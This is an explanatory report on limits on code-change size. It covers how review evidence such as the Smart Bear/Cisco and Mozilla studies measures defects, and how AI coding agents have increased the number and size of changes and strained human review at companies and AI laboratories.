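# Limits on Change Size and the Review of Large Automated Code Changes

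## What is being reviewed, and what is review for?

In code review, a programmer other than the author reads a change to a program before it becomes part of the shared code. Many software companies and open-source projects require it. Many also limit, by rule or by custom, how much an author may send for review at once, since reading code takes time and attention. Those limits developed when people typed the code, but AI coding agents, which write and edit programs on instruction, can now produce code faster than programmers can read it. A team that keeps its changes small gives up some of that speed in the hope that its reviewers will understand the code.

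A change is a set of edits that an author submits together for review. GitHub calls it a pull request, Google calls it a changelist (CL), and Meta calls it a diff.

### From edit to merge

Suppose a programmer at an online shop learns that customers who spend exactly €50 are paying for delivery, although the shop promises free delivery from €50 upwards. She finds the function that sets the fee and edits one line:

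```diff
 def delivery_fee(order):
     # Fee in euros
     total = order.total()
-    if total > 50:
+    if total >= 50:
         return 0
     else:
         return 4.99
```

This line-by-line display is called a diff. A minus sign marks a line the change removes, a plus sign marks a line it adds, and unmarked lines show where in the file the change occurs. In a second file, she adds a three-line automated test that creates an order of exactly €50 and checks that the fee is zero.

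Google describes what happens next in the code review chapter of its book on software engineering, and other companies' tools work in much the same way. The author uploads her edits and a written description of them, together called a snapshot, to the review tool. Automated tests run, and other programs may comment on suspicious patterns in the code. She reads the diff herself and then sends it to a reviewer. The reviewer attaches comments to particular lines, and might ask whether the basket page uses the same threshold. She replies, revises the code and uploads a new snapshot, and they may repeat this several times. When the reviewer is satisfied, he marks the change "looks good to me" (LGTM), and she merges it into the shared code.

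At Google, a change needs three approvals. Another engineer must confirm that the code is correct and comprehensible, an owner of that part of the code base must agree that the change belongs there, and someone the company has qualified in the programming language must confirm that the code follows its conventions. Usually one person gives all three approvals. An author who owns the directory and has the language qualification needs only the first, a colleague's LGTM ("looks good to me"). Google requires review for almost every change, so a five-line fix goes through the same process as a five-thousand-line rewrite.

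### What a diff leaves out

Git, the version control system behind GitHub, shows three unchanged lines on each side of an edit by default, according to its manual page, *git-diff(1)*. For the delivery fix, those lines happen to cover the whole function, but they don't show whether `order.total()` includes tax or subtracts a voucher, or where else the program uses `delivery_fee`. A diff also leaves out code that should have changed but didn't. If the basket page has its own copy of the old rule and tells customers to spend *more than* €50, it will now contradict the checkout, and the diff won't show the contradiction.

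A diff shows changes to a program's text, but not how the program behaves when it runs. The reviewer cannot read from it how many orders total exactly €50, or what happens when a rounding error turns 50 into 49.999. Test results provide some of this information, but only for the cases that someone thought to test.

Google warns its reviewers that four new lines may look harmless in the review tool but belong to a 50-line method that has grown too long, which they would see only in the full file. How much extra code reviewers need to read depends on how well they know it already. In *Expectations, outcomes, and challenges of modern code review*, Bacchelli and Bird (2013) observed and interviewed 17 people reviewing code at Microsoft, and surveyed 873 programmers and 165 managers there. Of the programmers, 91% said that unfamiliar files took longer to review, and one remarked that even a small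 unfamiliar change often meant reading far more code than the change contained. To understand a change, reviewers ran the code, emailed the author and, in 20 to 40% of cases, went to talk to the author in person.

So the length of a diff is a weak guide to the reading it demands. It is still what most size limits count.

### Counting changed lines

The usual measure of size is changed lines, which is the number of lines added plus the number removed. The delivery fix has two changed lines in the function, because Git records an edited line as one removal and one addition, and five when the test is included. One participant in GitLab's *Decide how to measure changes in lines and line modifications*, a discussion at another code-hosting company, objects to this double counting. In an example from the documentation of SciTools, which makes code analysis software, a 15-line file loses four lines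 and gains five, so it has nine changed lines. Counting each replaced line once reduces the total to six.

The line counts also depend on the algorithm that matches old lines to new ones, and Git offers several. According to *Analyzing and Evaluating the Behavior of Git Diff and Merge* (2025), the Myers and minimal algorithms aim for a short diff, while patience and histogram prioritize readability. *How Different Are Different diff Algorithms in Git?* (2019) compared Myers and histogram by hand and found that they can disagree even about which code an author added and deleted. This probably matters little for a limit of several hundred lines.

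A much bigger problem with counting changed lines is that it treats them all alike, although the work of reviewing 500 lines depends on what they do. If they delete an unused file, the reviewer only has to check whether anything still depends on it, and a search does that better than reading the file. If a tool generated them from a short definition, the reviewer should read the definition. If they rename a function in 250 places, the same edit repeats 250 times, and the danger is in the one place that breaks the pattern. If they are new logic, such as the rules for refunding a partly delivered order, almost any line may contain a decision that the reviewer has to check against what the shop intends.

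Teams that work with limits make such allowances. In the GitHub discussion *Support ignore deletions with "ignore_line_deletions" param*, a user of a tool that labels changes by size asks for it to skip deleted files but still count lines deleted from remaining files, because those deletions take effort to review. Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser, advises authors to keep changes below 500 lines including tests, but accepts that 200 lines of product code with 600 lines of repetitive tests might be fine. It also tells authors to separate refactoring, which reorganises code without altering what it does, from changes in behaviour, because a reviewer can check a pure move of code quickly. Google's *Small CLs* says that 200 lines in one file might be acceptable, but the same number spread across 50 files would usually be too many. It considers a change small if it has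 a single focus, and uses the line count as a rough proxy.

### From inspection meetings to review tools

Limits on how much to review at a sitting are older than review tools. Fagan's *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (1976) described a formal procedure he had developed at IBM. A good team had four members: a moderator, preferably from an unrelated project, and the program's designer, coder and tester. They studied the material alone and then met. One of them paraphrased the work aloud, covering every piece of logic and taking every branch at least once, while the others looked for errors. They recorded each error but did not look for solutions, which was outside the meeting's purpose. The author made the repairs afterwards, and if these touched more than 5% of the material, the team inspected all of it again.

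Fagan noticed that most teams found fewer errors after about two hours, so he capped sessions at that length and allowed two a day. For systems software he suggested a pace of 150 lines of code an hour, which implies a ceiling of about 300 lines a session. Teams inspected application programs several times faster.

Few organisations kept this up. Meetings were slow to arrange; Bacchelli and Bird cite an earlier finding that scheduling wasted 20% of the time a traditional inspection took. Inspections gave way to what Bacchelli and Bird call modern code review, which is informal, tool-based and routine. Reviewers read when it suits them, often in a different city from the author. Without a meeting, there is no set reading pace. Fagan's procedure required four people to sit through every branch, whereas a reviewer using a web page can approve 2,000 lines in a minute.

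### What reviewers want and what they get

In Bacchelli and Bird's survey, 44% of programmers and 44% of managers gave finding defects as their top reason for reviewing code. For 39% of programmers, the top reason was improving the code in ways unrelated to correctness, such as making it more readable or removing dead code. Fewer chose sharing knowledge, keeping the team aware of changes, or shared ownership of the code, though interviewees mentioned these repeatedly.

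The comments reviewers wrote had a different balance. Bacchelli and Bird sorted 570 comments from 200 discussion threads across Microsoft's products and found that 29% were about code improvements and 14% about defects. Of the 78 comments on defects, 65 were about logic, mostly simple mistakes such as a missed corner case, and only five were about security. *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*, a 2015 paper by Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford, gave similar figures for Microsoft. About 15% of comments pointed to a possible defect, and at least half were about maintainability, or how easily others will be able to work on the code later.

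The paper's title claims more than its figures support. One comment that prevents a loss of customer data may matter more than fifty about variable names, and a reviewer who has understood a change and found it sound may write nothing at all. Comment counts also don't show how many defects there were to find. Still, they make it hard to believe that catching bugs is most of what review does. Google regards correctness as a secondary benefit of review and cares more about whether other engineers can understand the code, now and as the code base grows.

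Bacchelli and Bird attribute the shortage of comments about serious defects to reviewers not understanding the changes well enough. Their respondents rated finding defects as the purpose of review that requires the most understanding of a change, and improving style as requiring noticeably less. Some interviewees admitted that people comment on formatting because it is easy. One senior developer had seen reviewers comment on formatting while missing security problems in the same code.

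Review also serves accountability. Managers at Microsoft wanted to be sure that nobody could slip a change in secretly, and Google keeps each review as a record that engineers can consult years later. AI has made accountability more pressing. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) notes that the Debian project and the security organisation OWASP require human review of every change, citing security and human responsibility. The same study surveyed developers at a large multinational company in the summer of 2026 and found that the other purposes of review were changing. Of the 322 who answered questions on how review had changed since AI began to write code, 71% said they now concentrated more on design and intent, and 62% said reviewing felt less like mentoring. They split almost evenly, 43% to 38%, on whether review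 had become less useful for maintaining their understanding of the code base.

A size limit helps with some of these purposes more than others. It should help most with errors that are visible in the lines themselves, because a reader can follow each branch of a short diff. It may do little for someone judging a design, who needs to see the parts together and may now receive them one at a time. Its effect on shared knowledge could go either way, because colleagues hear about the work more often but in smaller pieces. Accountability depends on whether the approver read the change, and people can approve 50 lines without reading them as easily as 500. If reviewers are turning towards design and intent, a size limit helps least with the work that is becoming a larger part of their job.

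### Two ways to measure what reviewers find

Claims that large changes get worse reviews rest on two measures that are easy to confuse. The detection rate is the share of the defects present in a change that its reviewers find. Fagan called it error detection efficiency:

$$\text{detection rate} = \frac{\text{defects found in review}}{\text{defects present before review}} \times 100$$

Defect density found is the number of defects that reviewers find per 1,000 lines reviewed. The two can move in opposite directions, as three invented changes show:

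| Lines | Defects present | Defects found | Detection rate | Defect density found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 2 | 50% | 20 per 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 8 | 80% | 8 per 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 40 | 8 | 20% | 8 per 1,000 |

Reviewers missed half the defects in the 100-line change and a fifth of those in the first 1,000-line change, yet the 100-line change got the best review when judged by density. The two long changes have the same density, although one team caught most of the defects and the other missed most of them.

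Researchers still often report density, as the much-cited study of reviews at Cisco does, because nobody knows at the time of the review how many defects are present, and they may never find out. Fagan could give a detection rate for one program, written at the insurer Aetna, because he followed it through testing and six months of use. Inspections of its design and code found 38 errors per 1,000 statements, and unit tests found another 8, so the inspections caught 82% of the known errors (38 of every 46). The true rate may be lower, because the total excludes errors that had not surfaced by then.

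Error density is also unstable for short changes. In Fagan's table of modules, one module of 128 lines has four errors, or 31 per 1,000 lines. If the inspectors had found one fewer, the figure would have been 23. Fagan suggests using the detection rate to estimate how many errors remain. If inspections catch half of all errors and one inspection finds ten, about ten are left. This works only if the detection rate is stable across different pieces of code. If the rate falls as changes grow, the estimate will be too low for large changes.

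Both measures count only defects. A reviewer might catch every bug in a change and still be unable to tell the next programmer why it was made, but colleagues who rely on the approval will assume that the reviewer can. The question about size therefore includes how much change a person can approve and still have understood.

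## What have AI agents done to the size and number of changes?

Since companies adopted AI coding agents, their reviewers have had more changes to read, and the changes have tended to be longer. Companies differ considerably in how much of the extra reading comes from the number of changes and how much from their length. The difference matters because a size limit can shorten changes but cannot reduce their number.

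*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company of several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set the goal of using AI to double merged changes per engineer within a year. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports a year's growth at Meta in arguing for a system that approves low-risk changes automatically. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, a working paper by the Harvard economists Fiona Chen and James Stratton, covers 655 firms. Woodruff's newsletter essay *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026) reports the results of the working paper's 14 November 2026 version.

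| Records | Comparison | Number of changes | Size of a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues, one company | Early 2025 to April 2026 | Up 109% per active developer | Median up 74%, from 35 to 61 changed lines |
| Adams and colleagues, Meta | One year to the next | Up 51% per developer | Up 105.9% in "significant lines" per human-landed diff |
| Woodruff, on Chen and Stratton's 655 firms | Before and after a firm adopts coding agents | Up 35.7% | Up about 6% |

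The 6% is calculated from two of Chen and Stratton's estimates. Lines of code rose by 44% and the number of changes by 35.7%, so the lines in each change hardly rose. At Meta, the size of diffs grew faster than their number. If both of Meta's figures describe the same diffs, each developer now merges ("lands") about three times as many lines as a year earlier. Meta attributes more than 80% of the growth in diffs per developer to agents. However, its size figure is an average, which a few enormous diffs can double even if the typical diff barely changes.

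The typical change at He and colleagues' company is still short, with a median about one-eighth of Chromium's 500-line guideline. The share of a developer's changes with 500 lines or more rose from 10% to 14% on average, so a limit at that level would have affected about one change in seven. Splitting those would have added to the number of changes, which was the larger problem. The goal counted merged changes, which gave developers a reason to split their work, but the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%.

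Change size also varies by agent. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) compared five coding agents in popular repositories and found that the median change by Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, was about eight times as large as in the other groups. The size of a team's changes may therefore depend more on which agent it uses and which tasks it assigns than on whether it uses agents at all.

### Separating AI from everything else

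Output at He and colleagues' company doubled while managers were pressing for more of it and the models were improving, so the doubling alone doesn't show what AI contributed. Because developers started using AI in different months, He and colleagues were able to compare each developer's output before and after starting, then subtract the change in output over the same months among developers whose use of AI had not changed.

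Suppose a developer goes from 20 changes a month to 30 after she starts using AI, while those colleagues go from 20 to 24. Her output has grown by a factor of 1.5 and theirs by 1.2, so the method credits AI with the ratio of the two, a 25% gain. Economists call this a staggered difference-in-differences design. The stricter version of the study's regression is:

$$\log(y_{it}) = \alpha_i + \lambda_t + \beta\,\mathrm{Adopted}_{it} + \varepsilon_{it}$$

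Here $y_{it}$ is the number of changes that developer $i$ wrote in month $t$. The term $\alpha_i$ absorbs whatever is constant about that developer, and $\lambda_t$ absorbs whatever affected everyone that month, such as a holiday or pressure from managers. $\mathrm{Adopted}_{it}$ is 1 in months when the developer used an AI tool and 0 otherwise, and $\varepsilon_{it}$ is the unexplained remainder. The estimate of $\beta$ is 0.201, which multiplies output by $e^{0.201}$, or about 1.22, on average over all the months of use. In a further model, the estimated gain is about 12% when a developer starts and rises to 46% at the level of use that developers had reached by April 2026.

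The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 changes from January 2024 to April 2026. The regressions use the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, of whom 451 adopted AI and 113 never did. The method assumes that, without AI, the adopters' output would have moved in parallel with their colleagues'. The adopters' output was flat relative to their colleagues' before adoption, which supports the assumption, but a developer may have decided to work harder in the same month she first used the tool. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain.

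Two other estimators, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet started, give gains of about 14% and 18%, but neither is statistically significant at the 5% level. The evidence that AI made changes longer is even weaker. With the monthly terms included, lines per change rise by about 12% on adoption, which is also not significant. AI fairly clearly increased the number of changes at this company, though the size of the increase is less certain, and it probably made changes longer.

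### Twice as many changes for each reviewer

The number of changes at the company grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to 1.5 times, so the load per reviewer roughly doubled. These figures describe the whole company over time and have no comparison group, so they are weaker evidence about causes than the estimates for individual developers.

As the number of changes grew, the share with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. If we count only the changes that a person reviewed, each reviewer's load grew by roughly 60% rather than 100%.

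The share of changes on which a human reviewer wrote a comment also fell, from 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed at about 50%. Because there were so many more changes, the median reviewer approved roughly twice as many without comment as before, but still commented on about three a month.

Approvals without comment grew from just over half of human-reviewed changes to about seven in ten. Such an approval can follow a careful reading, but it would be surprising if the code had improved enough to explain the increase. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month, allowing for size, those labelled as AI-written drew about 9% more human comments than the others and took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merge. It seems more likely that silent approvals increased because reviewers were short of time and chose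 which changes to review closely.

The company's overall merge times recovered because fewer changes went through careful review, not because careful review got faster. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of changes that received written comments took more than about 63 hours from first commit to merge. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026.

### What flat revert rates can show

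Reverts, which are changes that undo earlier ones, fell slightly as a share of all changes, and a developer's own share of reverts did not rise after they adopted AI. This is decent evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, because developers should have had to undo more changes if thinner review had let through many that immediately broke the product.

It is much weaker evidence that the missing reviews didn't matter. He and colleagues counted the reverts, so their figures don't show whether a human had reviewed the code being reverted. A revert also requires someone to notice the fault and choose to undo the change rather than repair it. An online shop that miscalculates refunds on partly delivered orders might not notice for months, and by then other code may depend on the faulty function, so a programmer would probably write a fix instead.

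At April 2026 levels of AI use, bug-fix changes per developer had grown to 2.6 times their earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for changes of all kinds. He and colleagues could not tell whether the fixes dealt with old defects or new ones. They did find that in the week after merging an AI-written change, developers were 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a fix in the same repository than after merging other changes, but also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature. Developers were busier in general, which is reassuring, although this comparison doesn't show whether a fix touched the same code.

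Reverts also don't measure most of what reviewers comment on. At Microsoft, far more review comments were about maintainability than about defects. If reviewers stopped commenting on maintainability, a company could go a long time without seeing a rise in reverts.

### Slower review at other firms

Chen and Stratton found a different response in data from Jellyfish, a service that tracks engineering work. The data include 445 million events from 720,542 engineers between January 2021 and August 2026. They too compare firms before and after adopting AI tools, using the differences in adoption dates. According to Woodruff, firms that adopted coding agents took 56.1% longer to approve a change. Changes waited 59.9% longer for a reviewer, active review took 58.5% longer, and comments per change rose by 38.6%. Chen and Stratton estimate that labour spent on review rose by 43.4% while labour spent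 on coding fell by 22.7%.

Woodruff had written that most teams respond to large volumes of code by rubber-stamping them. He read the paper the next day and withdrew the claim. Bug reports per developer had not changed significantly either, and he now describes review as a safeguard that is working under heavy load.

More comments don't necessarily mean better review, since worse code also attracts comments. Still, the contrast with the company in He and colleagues' study is large. One plausible reason is that the company's goal rewarded merged changes and it later began approving some changes automatically, whereas the typical firm in the larger sample let its queue grow. Woodruff cautions that firms that pay to analyse their engineering are probably more disciplined than most, and that counting bug reports is very different from counting outages. The paper has not been peer reviewed.

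Much of the extra code did not become finished work. Resolved issues, the tasks and bugs that teams mark as done, rose by only 13.7%, a result the economists call borderline. In their simulation of the next five years, software output rises by 57.8% if review stays at its current pace and by 341.4% if review speeds up as fast as coding. Forecasts this far apart depend heavily on the economists' model, but they give executives a reason to want faster review, even if no one reads the code.

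Press reports of the paper give lower figures. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* covers an earlier version, in which lines rose by 30% and changes by 23%, with no significant rise in completed software. The article's summary gives 49% as the rise in comments per change, but its body gives 35% for comments and 49% for review time. The body must be right, because it also gives an increase in average review time from 7.03 days to 10.48, which is 49%.

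Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a similar gap between code and finished software. Commits, the saved steps that make up a change, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. The paper estimates an elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort of 0.25. At zero, the two would work only in fixed proportions, so a value this low implies that extra AI output adds little unless people also do more work.

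### What reviewers notice

Newman and colleagues asked developers whether the changes they reviewed were too large for them, which records of this kind don't show. They first interviewed 24 developers with heavy review loads at the same company, then ran a survey that drew 2,590 usable responses, though only some respondents saw each question. Of those asked, 47% said they encountered a change that was too large at least half the time. Among developers who had worked there or elsewhere before AI-assisted authoring, 60% said this now happened more often and 13% said less often.

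Keeping up with the number and pace of reviews had become harder for 56% of respondents and easier for 22%. More than a third said that at least half the time they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted. One interviewee said that colleagues in a hurry "want an approval, they don't want a review".

Part of the difficulty is that some authors do not understand their own changes. Almost half of respondents (49%) said it was now more common for an author to be unable to explain or justify a change, while 26% said it was less common. Descriptions had improved, however. Respondents were more likely to say that descriptions now lacked the context they needed less often (47%) than more often (20%). An agent can write a helpful description for an author who couldn't answer a question about the code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 practitioners in 31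 countries, who did not reject AI-written changes as a class but wanted a limited scope, evidence of testing and a person who would take responsibility after the merge.

These are recollections, and about 9% of the people Newman and colleagues emailed gave usable responses. Developers who struggle with review may have been more likely to answer. Tired reviewers may also describe changes as too large when they would have found them manageable two years ago. But these biases alone can't easily explain the gap between 60% and 13%, which is also consistent with the growth in change size at Meta.

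Of all respondents, 82% had used AI to review code. Most who answered a question about its effects thought it improved their reviews (78%) and made them faster (68%). Yet those who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up (a correlation of 0.16). Interviewees had turned to the tools because they were overwhelmed, so heavy workloads may explain the correlation, rather than the tools slowing people down. Still, the result suggests that any time the tools save has not been enough to offset the extra work.

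### Open-source AI projects and the laboratories

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, measured code review in the public repositories of 224 organisations with AI projects. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before they could detect any AI-written changes, with the three quarters to June 2026. In the later period, the median regular contributor submitted 183% more code, and 17% of changes showed traces of AI, which is a minimum because many authors leave none.

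People still reviewed about 80% of changes without detectable AI use, as they had in 2024. The rate for changes with detectable AI use was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap vanished when Bodkin and colleagues weighted the figures by contributor, so a few prolific accounts probably caused it. They separately analysed 42 accounts that had each used automation to merge at least 300 changes in a single quarter. People reviewed about half of those accounts' changes in early 2024 and less than 30% by 2026. Among repositories active throughout the period, the 2026 figure was around 40%.

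In the changes that people did review, the number of human comments per 1,000 lines fell even further, to 36% of its 2024 level where there were signs of AI and 46% where there were none. Bodkin and colleagues see this as a sign of reduced attention. But like defect density, this measure falls when changes get longer, even if reviewers write as much as before. They also counted no more than 20 comments per reviewer on any change, which lowers the rate for the largest ones. The amount of code grew almost threefold, so the rate would have fallen by roughly this much if reviewers had written about as many comments as in 2024, although each line would still have received fewer.

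Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which build such agents, each report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. In *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 report that Bodkin and colleagues quote, Anthropic predicts that human review will become the bottleneck in AI development if it cannot keep pace with the company's model, Claude. An Anthropic employee describes days when everything breaks and they realise they have no idea what they have been doing.

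The OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more. A colleague who posts as "roon" said that researchers now have to ask one copy of a model to read what another has produced, and that people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations earlier. These are remarks by individuals, and neither gives a rate of review to compare with the figures from other companies.

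Anthropic publishes the share of its research and development that Claude "leads", which had reached 26% in August 2026. Claude leads a task if it does most of the work from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. Bodkin and colleagues point out that this definition doesn't require the person who approves the result to understand it.

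## Do reviewers find fewer defects in larger changes?

Reviewers report fewer defects per line when a change is large, but this doesn't show whether they miss a larger share of the defects. The common advice to review no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time is based on a 2006 study that could not measure that share, and later research provides only partial evidence about it.

### The study behind the 200-to-400-line rule

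Smart Bear, which sold a review tool called Code Collaborator, ran the study with the Cisco team that made the conferencing software MeetingPlace. According to Smart Bear's summary for the website CM Crossroads, 50 developers on three continents used the tool for 10 months to review every change before it entered the shared code. They completed 2,500 reviews covering 3.2 million lines. The average of 1,280 lines per review is over three times the maximum that Smart Bear later recommended, although a few very large changes could account for this.

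The tool recorded the lines under review, the hours people spent and the defects they logged, but Smart Bear did not consider the defect log reliable enough. According to Conley's *Smart Bear, Cisco, and the Largest Study on Code Review Ever*, the company instead drew 300 of the 2,500 reviews at random, read the discussion in each and counted the defects by hand. It defined a defect as any change to the code that would not have happened without the review. Jason Cohen, Smart Bear's founder, told the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's that reviewers commonly find a problem in a code comment or ask for a better one, so the total probably includes many corrections that no user would have noticed.

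By this count, 61% of the reviews found no defects. The average was 32 defects per 1,000 lines, and the reviews that found defects ranged from 10 to 130 per 1,000. Smart Bear plotted defect density against the number of lines under review. The density was often several times the average below 200 lines and dropped sharply above that. Smart Bear's white paper *Best Practices for Peer Code Review* describes it in a caption as almost zero after 400 lines.

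A second chart plotted defect density against reading speed. Reviewers who covered fewer than 400 lines an hour found more defects per line than average. In reviews faster than 450 lines an hour, the density was below average 87% of the time. Smart Bear advised teams to keep reviews under 200 lines if possible and never to exceed 400, to read no faster than 300 to 500 lines an hour, and to stop after 60 to 90 minutes.

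These numbers are less exact than they look. The white paper puts the drop at 200 lines in one place and at 300 in another. MacIver (2016), in *Review of a book that reviews (code) reviewing*, could not tell whether Smart Bear's 200 lines meant lines added or lines in the diff. The company's summary also wrongly derives the one-hour limit from its limits of 400 lines at once and 400 lines an hour. Reviewing 400 lines at that speed or slower takes at least an hour, so the time limit needs its own evidence. Conley reports that the full study did find a steep decline after about an hour, and Fagan had seen inspection teams become less effective after two.

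### What a lower density can mean

The density that reviewers find depends on the code as well as on how well they read it:

$$\text{defect density found} = \text{detection rate} \times \text{defect density present}$$

Suppose a reviewer finds four defects in a 100-line change and four in a 1,000-line change. If both changes contained 50 defects per 1,000 lines, she caught four of five in the short one and four of 50 in the long one, so her detection rate fell from 80% to 8%. If each change contained five defects in total, she caught 80% both times. Smart Bear measured only the defects found per line, not the number present, so its data can't distinguish between these cases.

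Large changes could easily contain fewer defects per line because they are more likely to include generated files, mass renames or code copied from elsewhere. The largest change that Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, accepted in 2013 imported a library of about 1.1 million lines. If reviewers had found ten problems in it, the defect density would have been close to zero, however carefully they had read. Smart Bear's own rule of thumb is that reviewers should expect at least 50 defects per 1,000 lines of new code but only 20 to 30 in mature code. Reviewing mature code instead of new code could therefore halve the density even if reviewers were just as attentive.

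Defect density also depends on how closely reviewers look. Cohen gave Dr. Dobb's the example of a risky piece of code that a team assigns to its best people and then reviews by objecting to every little thing, so the density is high because everyone is worried. If teams tend to make small, cautious edits to their most delicate code, those edits will have a high density for the same reason.

Calculating defects per 1,000 lines also makes the highest points on the chart fall steeply as reviews get longer, even if reviewers are equally good at every length. A review that finds one defect in ten lines has a density of 100 per 1,000, and a 1,000-line review would have to find 100 defects to match it. Very high densities can therefore appear only among short reviews, unless the code is extremely bad. The average density for short reviews need not be higher, because many of them find nothing and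 count as zero.

Smart Bear took low defect density in large changes as a sign of worse reviewing, but elsewhere in the same study it attributed low density to better code. In about 15% of reviews, the author had annotated the change to guide the reviewer, and the density in these reviews never exceeded 30. Authors might have caught their own mistakes while writing the notes, or the notes might have lulled the reviewers. Smart Bear examined 300 annotated reviews, saw reviewers arguing with the notes and asking about other parts of the code, and concluded that the code was better. Conley was not persuaded and wanted to know how often reviewers had found defects in the annotated lines. Smart Bear's summary mentions no similar examination of reviews of large changes.

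The company may still be right, since people probably read the last 500 lines of a long diff less carefully than the first 50. However, the Cisco data can't show how much less carefully, or that the decline starts at 200 lines. SmartBear also had an interest in the result, and presents the study on its website next to a Cisco manager's praise for the product.

### Size or reading time?

The Cisco figures support giving reviewers enough time more than they support limiting the size of a change. Defect density is defects found per hour divided by lines read per hour, and Smart Bear reported that reviewers found about 15 defects an hour whatever the size of the review. At that rate, a reviewer would find 50 defects per 1,000 lines when reading 300 lines an hour, 30 when reading 500, and 15 when reading 1,000. The average density of 32 defects per 1,000 lines corresponds to about 470 lines an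 hour, which is close to the speed at which Smart Bear saw density fall below average. So the chart of reading speed may show little more than reviewers finding a fairly steady number of defects per hour while reading more or fewer lines.

Smart Bear also found no clear relation between the length of a change and how fast reviewers read it. If reviewers read long and short changes at the same speed and find the same number of defects per hour, they should find the same number per line, so defect density should not fall with size. At least one of these three findings must be less exact than it sounds, most likely the steady hourly rate. Smart Bear inferred that rate from the 94% of reviews that found fewer than 20 defects an hour, but this shows only an upper limit, and reviews that found nothing also fall below it. Conley's explanation is that reviewers work at a steady rate for about an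 hour and then tire. MacIver similarly suspected that the 200-line limit might really be a limit on how much people can read in an hour.

The effect of a size limit depends on how reviewers allot their time. Suppose a reviewer gives every change half an hour, regardless of length. If the author splits 1,000 lines into five changes, the same code gets two and a half hours of attention. But if the reviewer has only half an hour for the whole job, splitting the code adds no time. The second case may be more common at companies where the review load has doubled.

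Some evidence suggests that reviewers do not allow enough extra time for large changes. *Effectiveness of code reviews* (2024), a blog post, summarises a study of one commercial product in which reviewers of larger changes were less engaged and gave less feedback, and review time did not rise in proportion to size. This could be because reviewers set aside a fixed amount of time for each review, or because large changes contain more lines that nobody needs to read.

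### Where the 70 to 90% figure comes from

Smart Bear's white paper says that a team that reviews 200 to 400 lines over 60 to 90 minutes should get "a 70-90% yield", meaning that if a change had ten defects, the reviewers would find seven to nine. This is a claim about the detection rate, but the white paper gives no count of the defects that reviewers missed. Its list of definitions describes defect density as the number of defects people find, "not how many there are".

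Bitpipe's *11 Best Practices for Peer Code Review*, a page advertising the white paper, attributes the 70 to 90% yield to "a study by Cisco". The figure does not appear among the results in Smart Bear's summary for CM Crossroads or in the conclusions that Conley quotes from the full study, and the Cisco data do not support any estimate of yield. The range may have come from older research on formal inspections. Fagan's 82% for the Aetna program falls within that range, but it covers inspections of the design as well as the code.

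Other figures may come from the same company's results, so advice that appears in several places may not have independent support. Entropic Thoughts' *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* tells readers to expect about one defect every ten minutes during the first hour of review, provided they read fewer than 50 lines in that time. Its source is *Making Software*, a 2010 collection in which Cohen wrote the chapter on modern code review.

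### Bugs that passed review at Mozilla

A better test is to look for defects after the review. In *Investigating Code Review Quality* (2015), Kononenko, Baysal and colleagues did this for changes that Mozilla merged in 2013. They used a method called SZZ to link 28,127 reviews by 469 reviewers to the later history of the code.

SZZ works backwards from a bug fix. It finds the earlier change that last touched the lines the fix removed or replaced, and attributes the bug to that change unless it was merged after the bug was reported. Kononenko and colleagues counted a review as having missed a bug if SZZ attributed one to the change approved in that review. By this standard, 54% of reviews missed at least one bug.

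That share is probably too high. Mozilla's issue tracker did not separate bugs from requests for new features, so Kononenko and colleagues treated every later change as a fix. If a programmer replaced a sound line to add a feature, SZZ could count the change that had introduced the line as the source of a bug. Kononenko and colleagues also checked 429 of SZZ's candidates by hand and found that 9% had changed only comments, blank lines or formatting.

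They then used a regression to estimate how several characteristics of a change and its reviewer were related to missed bugs, holding the others constant. Larger changes were more likely to have a missed bug in every part of Mozilla they examined. The coefficient for size was 0.102 on a logarithmic scale. If the logarithms are natural, doubling the changed lines raises the probability of a missed bug by about 7 percentage points, and going from the median of 34 lines to 340 raises it by about 23 points. Doubling the number of files adds another 4 points.

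The reviewer's workload and experience also mattered, but much less. By the same calculation, doubling the number of reviews waiting for a reviewer raises the chance of a missed bug by about 1 point, and doubling the reviewer's experience lowers it by about 1 point. Changes that Mozilla sent to one of its most senior engineers for a second, "super" review were about 14 points less likely to have a missed bug. All the measures together explained only 13% of the variation, so the model leaves out most of what determines whether reviewers miss a bug.

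The link between size and missed bugs is solid evidence that large changes are riskier to merge, but only weak evidence that people review them worse. Kononenko and colleagues recorded whether reviewers missed any bugs in a change, not how many they missed or what share they caught, and a longer change has more places for a bug to be. Suppose reviewers miss at least one bug in half of all 34-line changes. If each tenth of a 340-line change had the same independent chance of a missed bug, 99.9% of those longer changes would have at least one. The rate would rise by 50 points with no decline in the quality of review, about twice the 23-point rise the regression implies. Real bugs cluster, and a linear model describes probabilities poorly, so this doesn't prove that reviewers do better on long changes, but the regression result gives no sign that they do worse.

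The Mozilla data also exclude the changes that worry people most. Kononenko and colleagues removed the largest 5% of changes, those over 650 lines, to exclude imported libraries and mass refactoring. A team deciding whether to allow changes of 2,000 lines can therefore learn little from these data.

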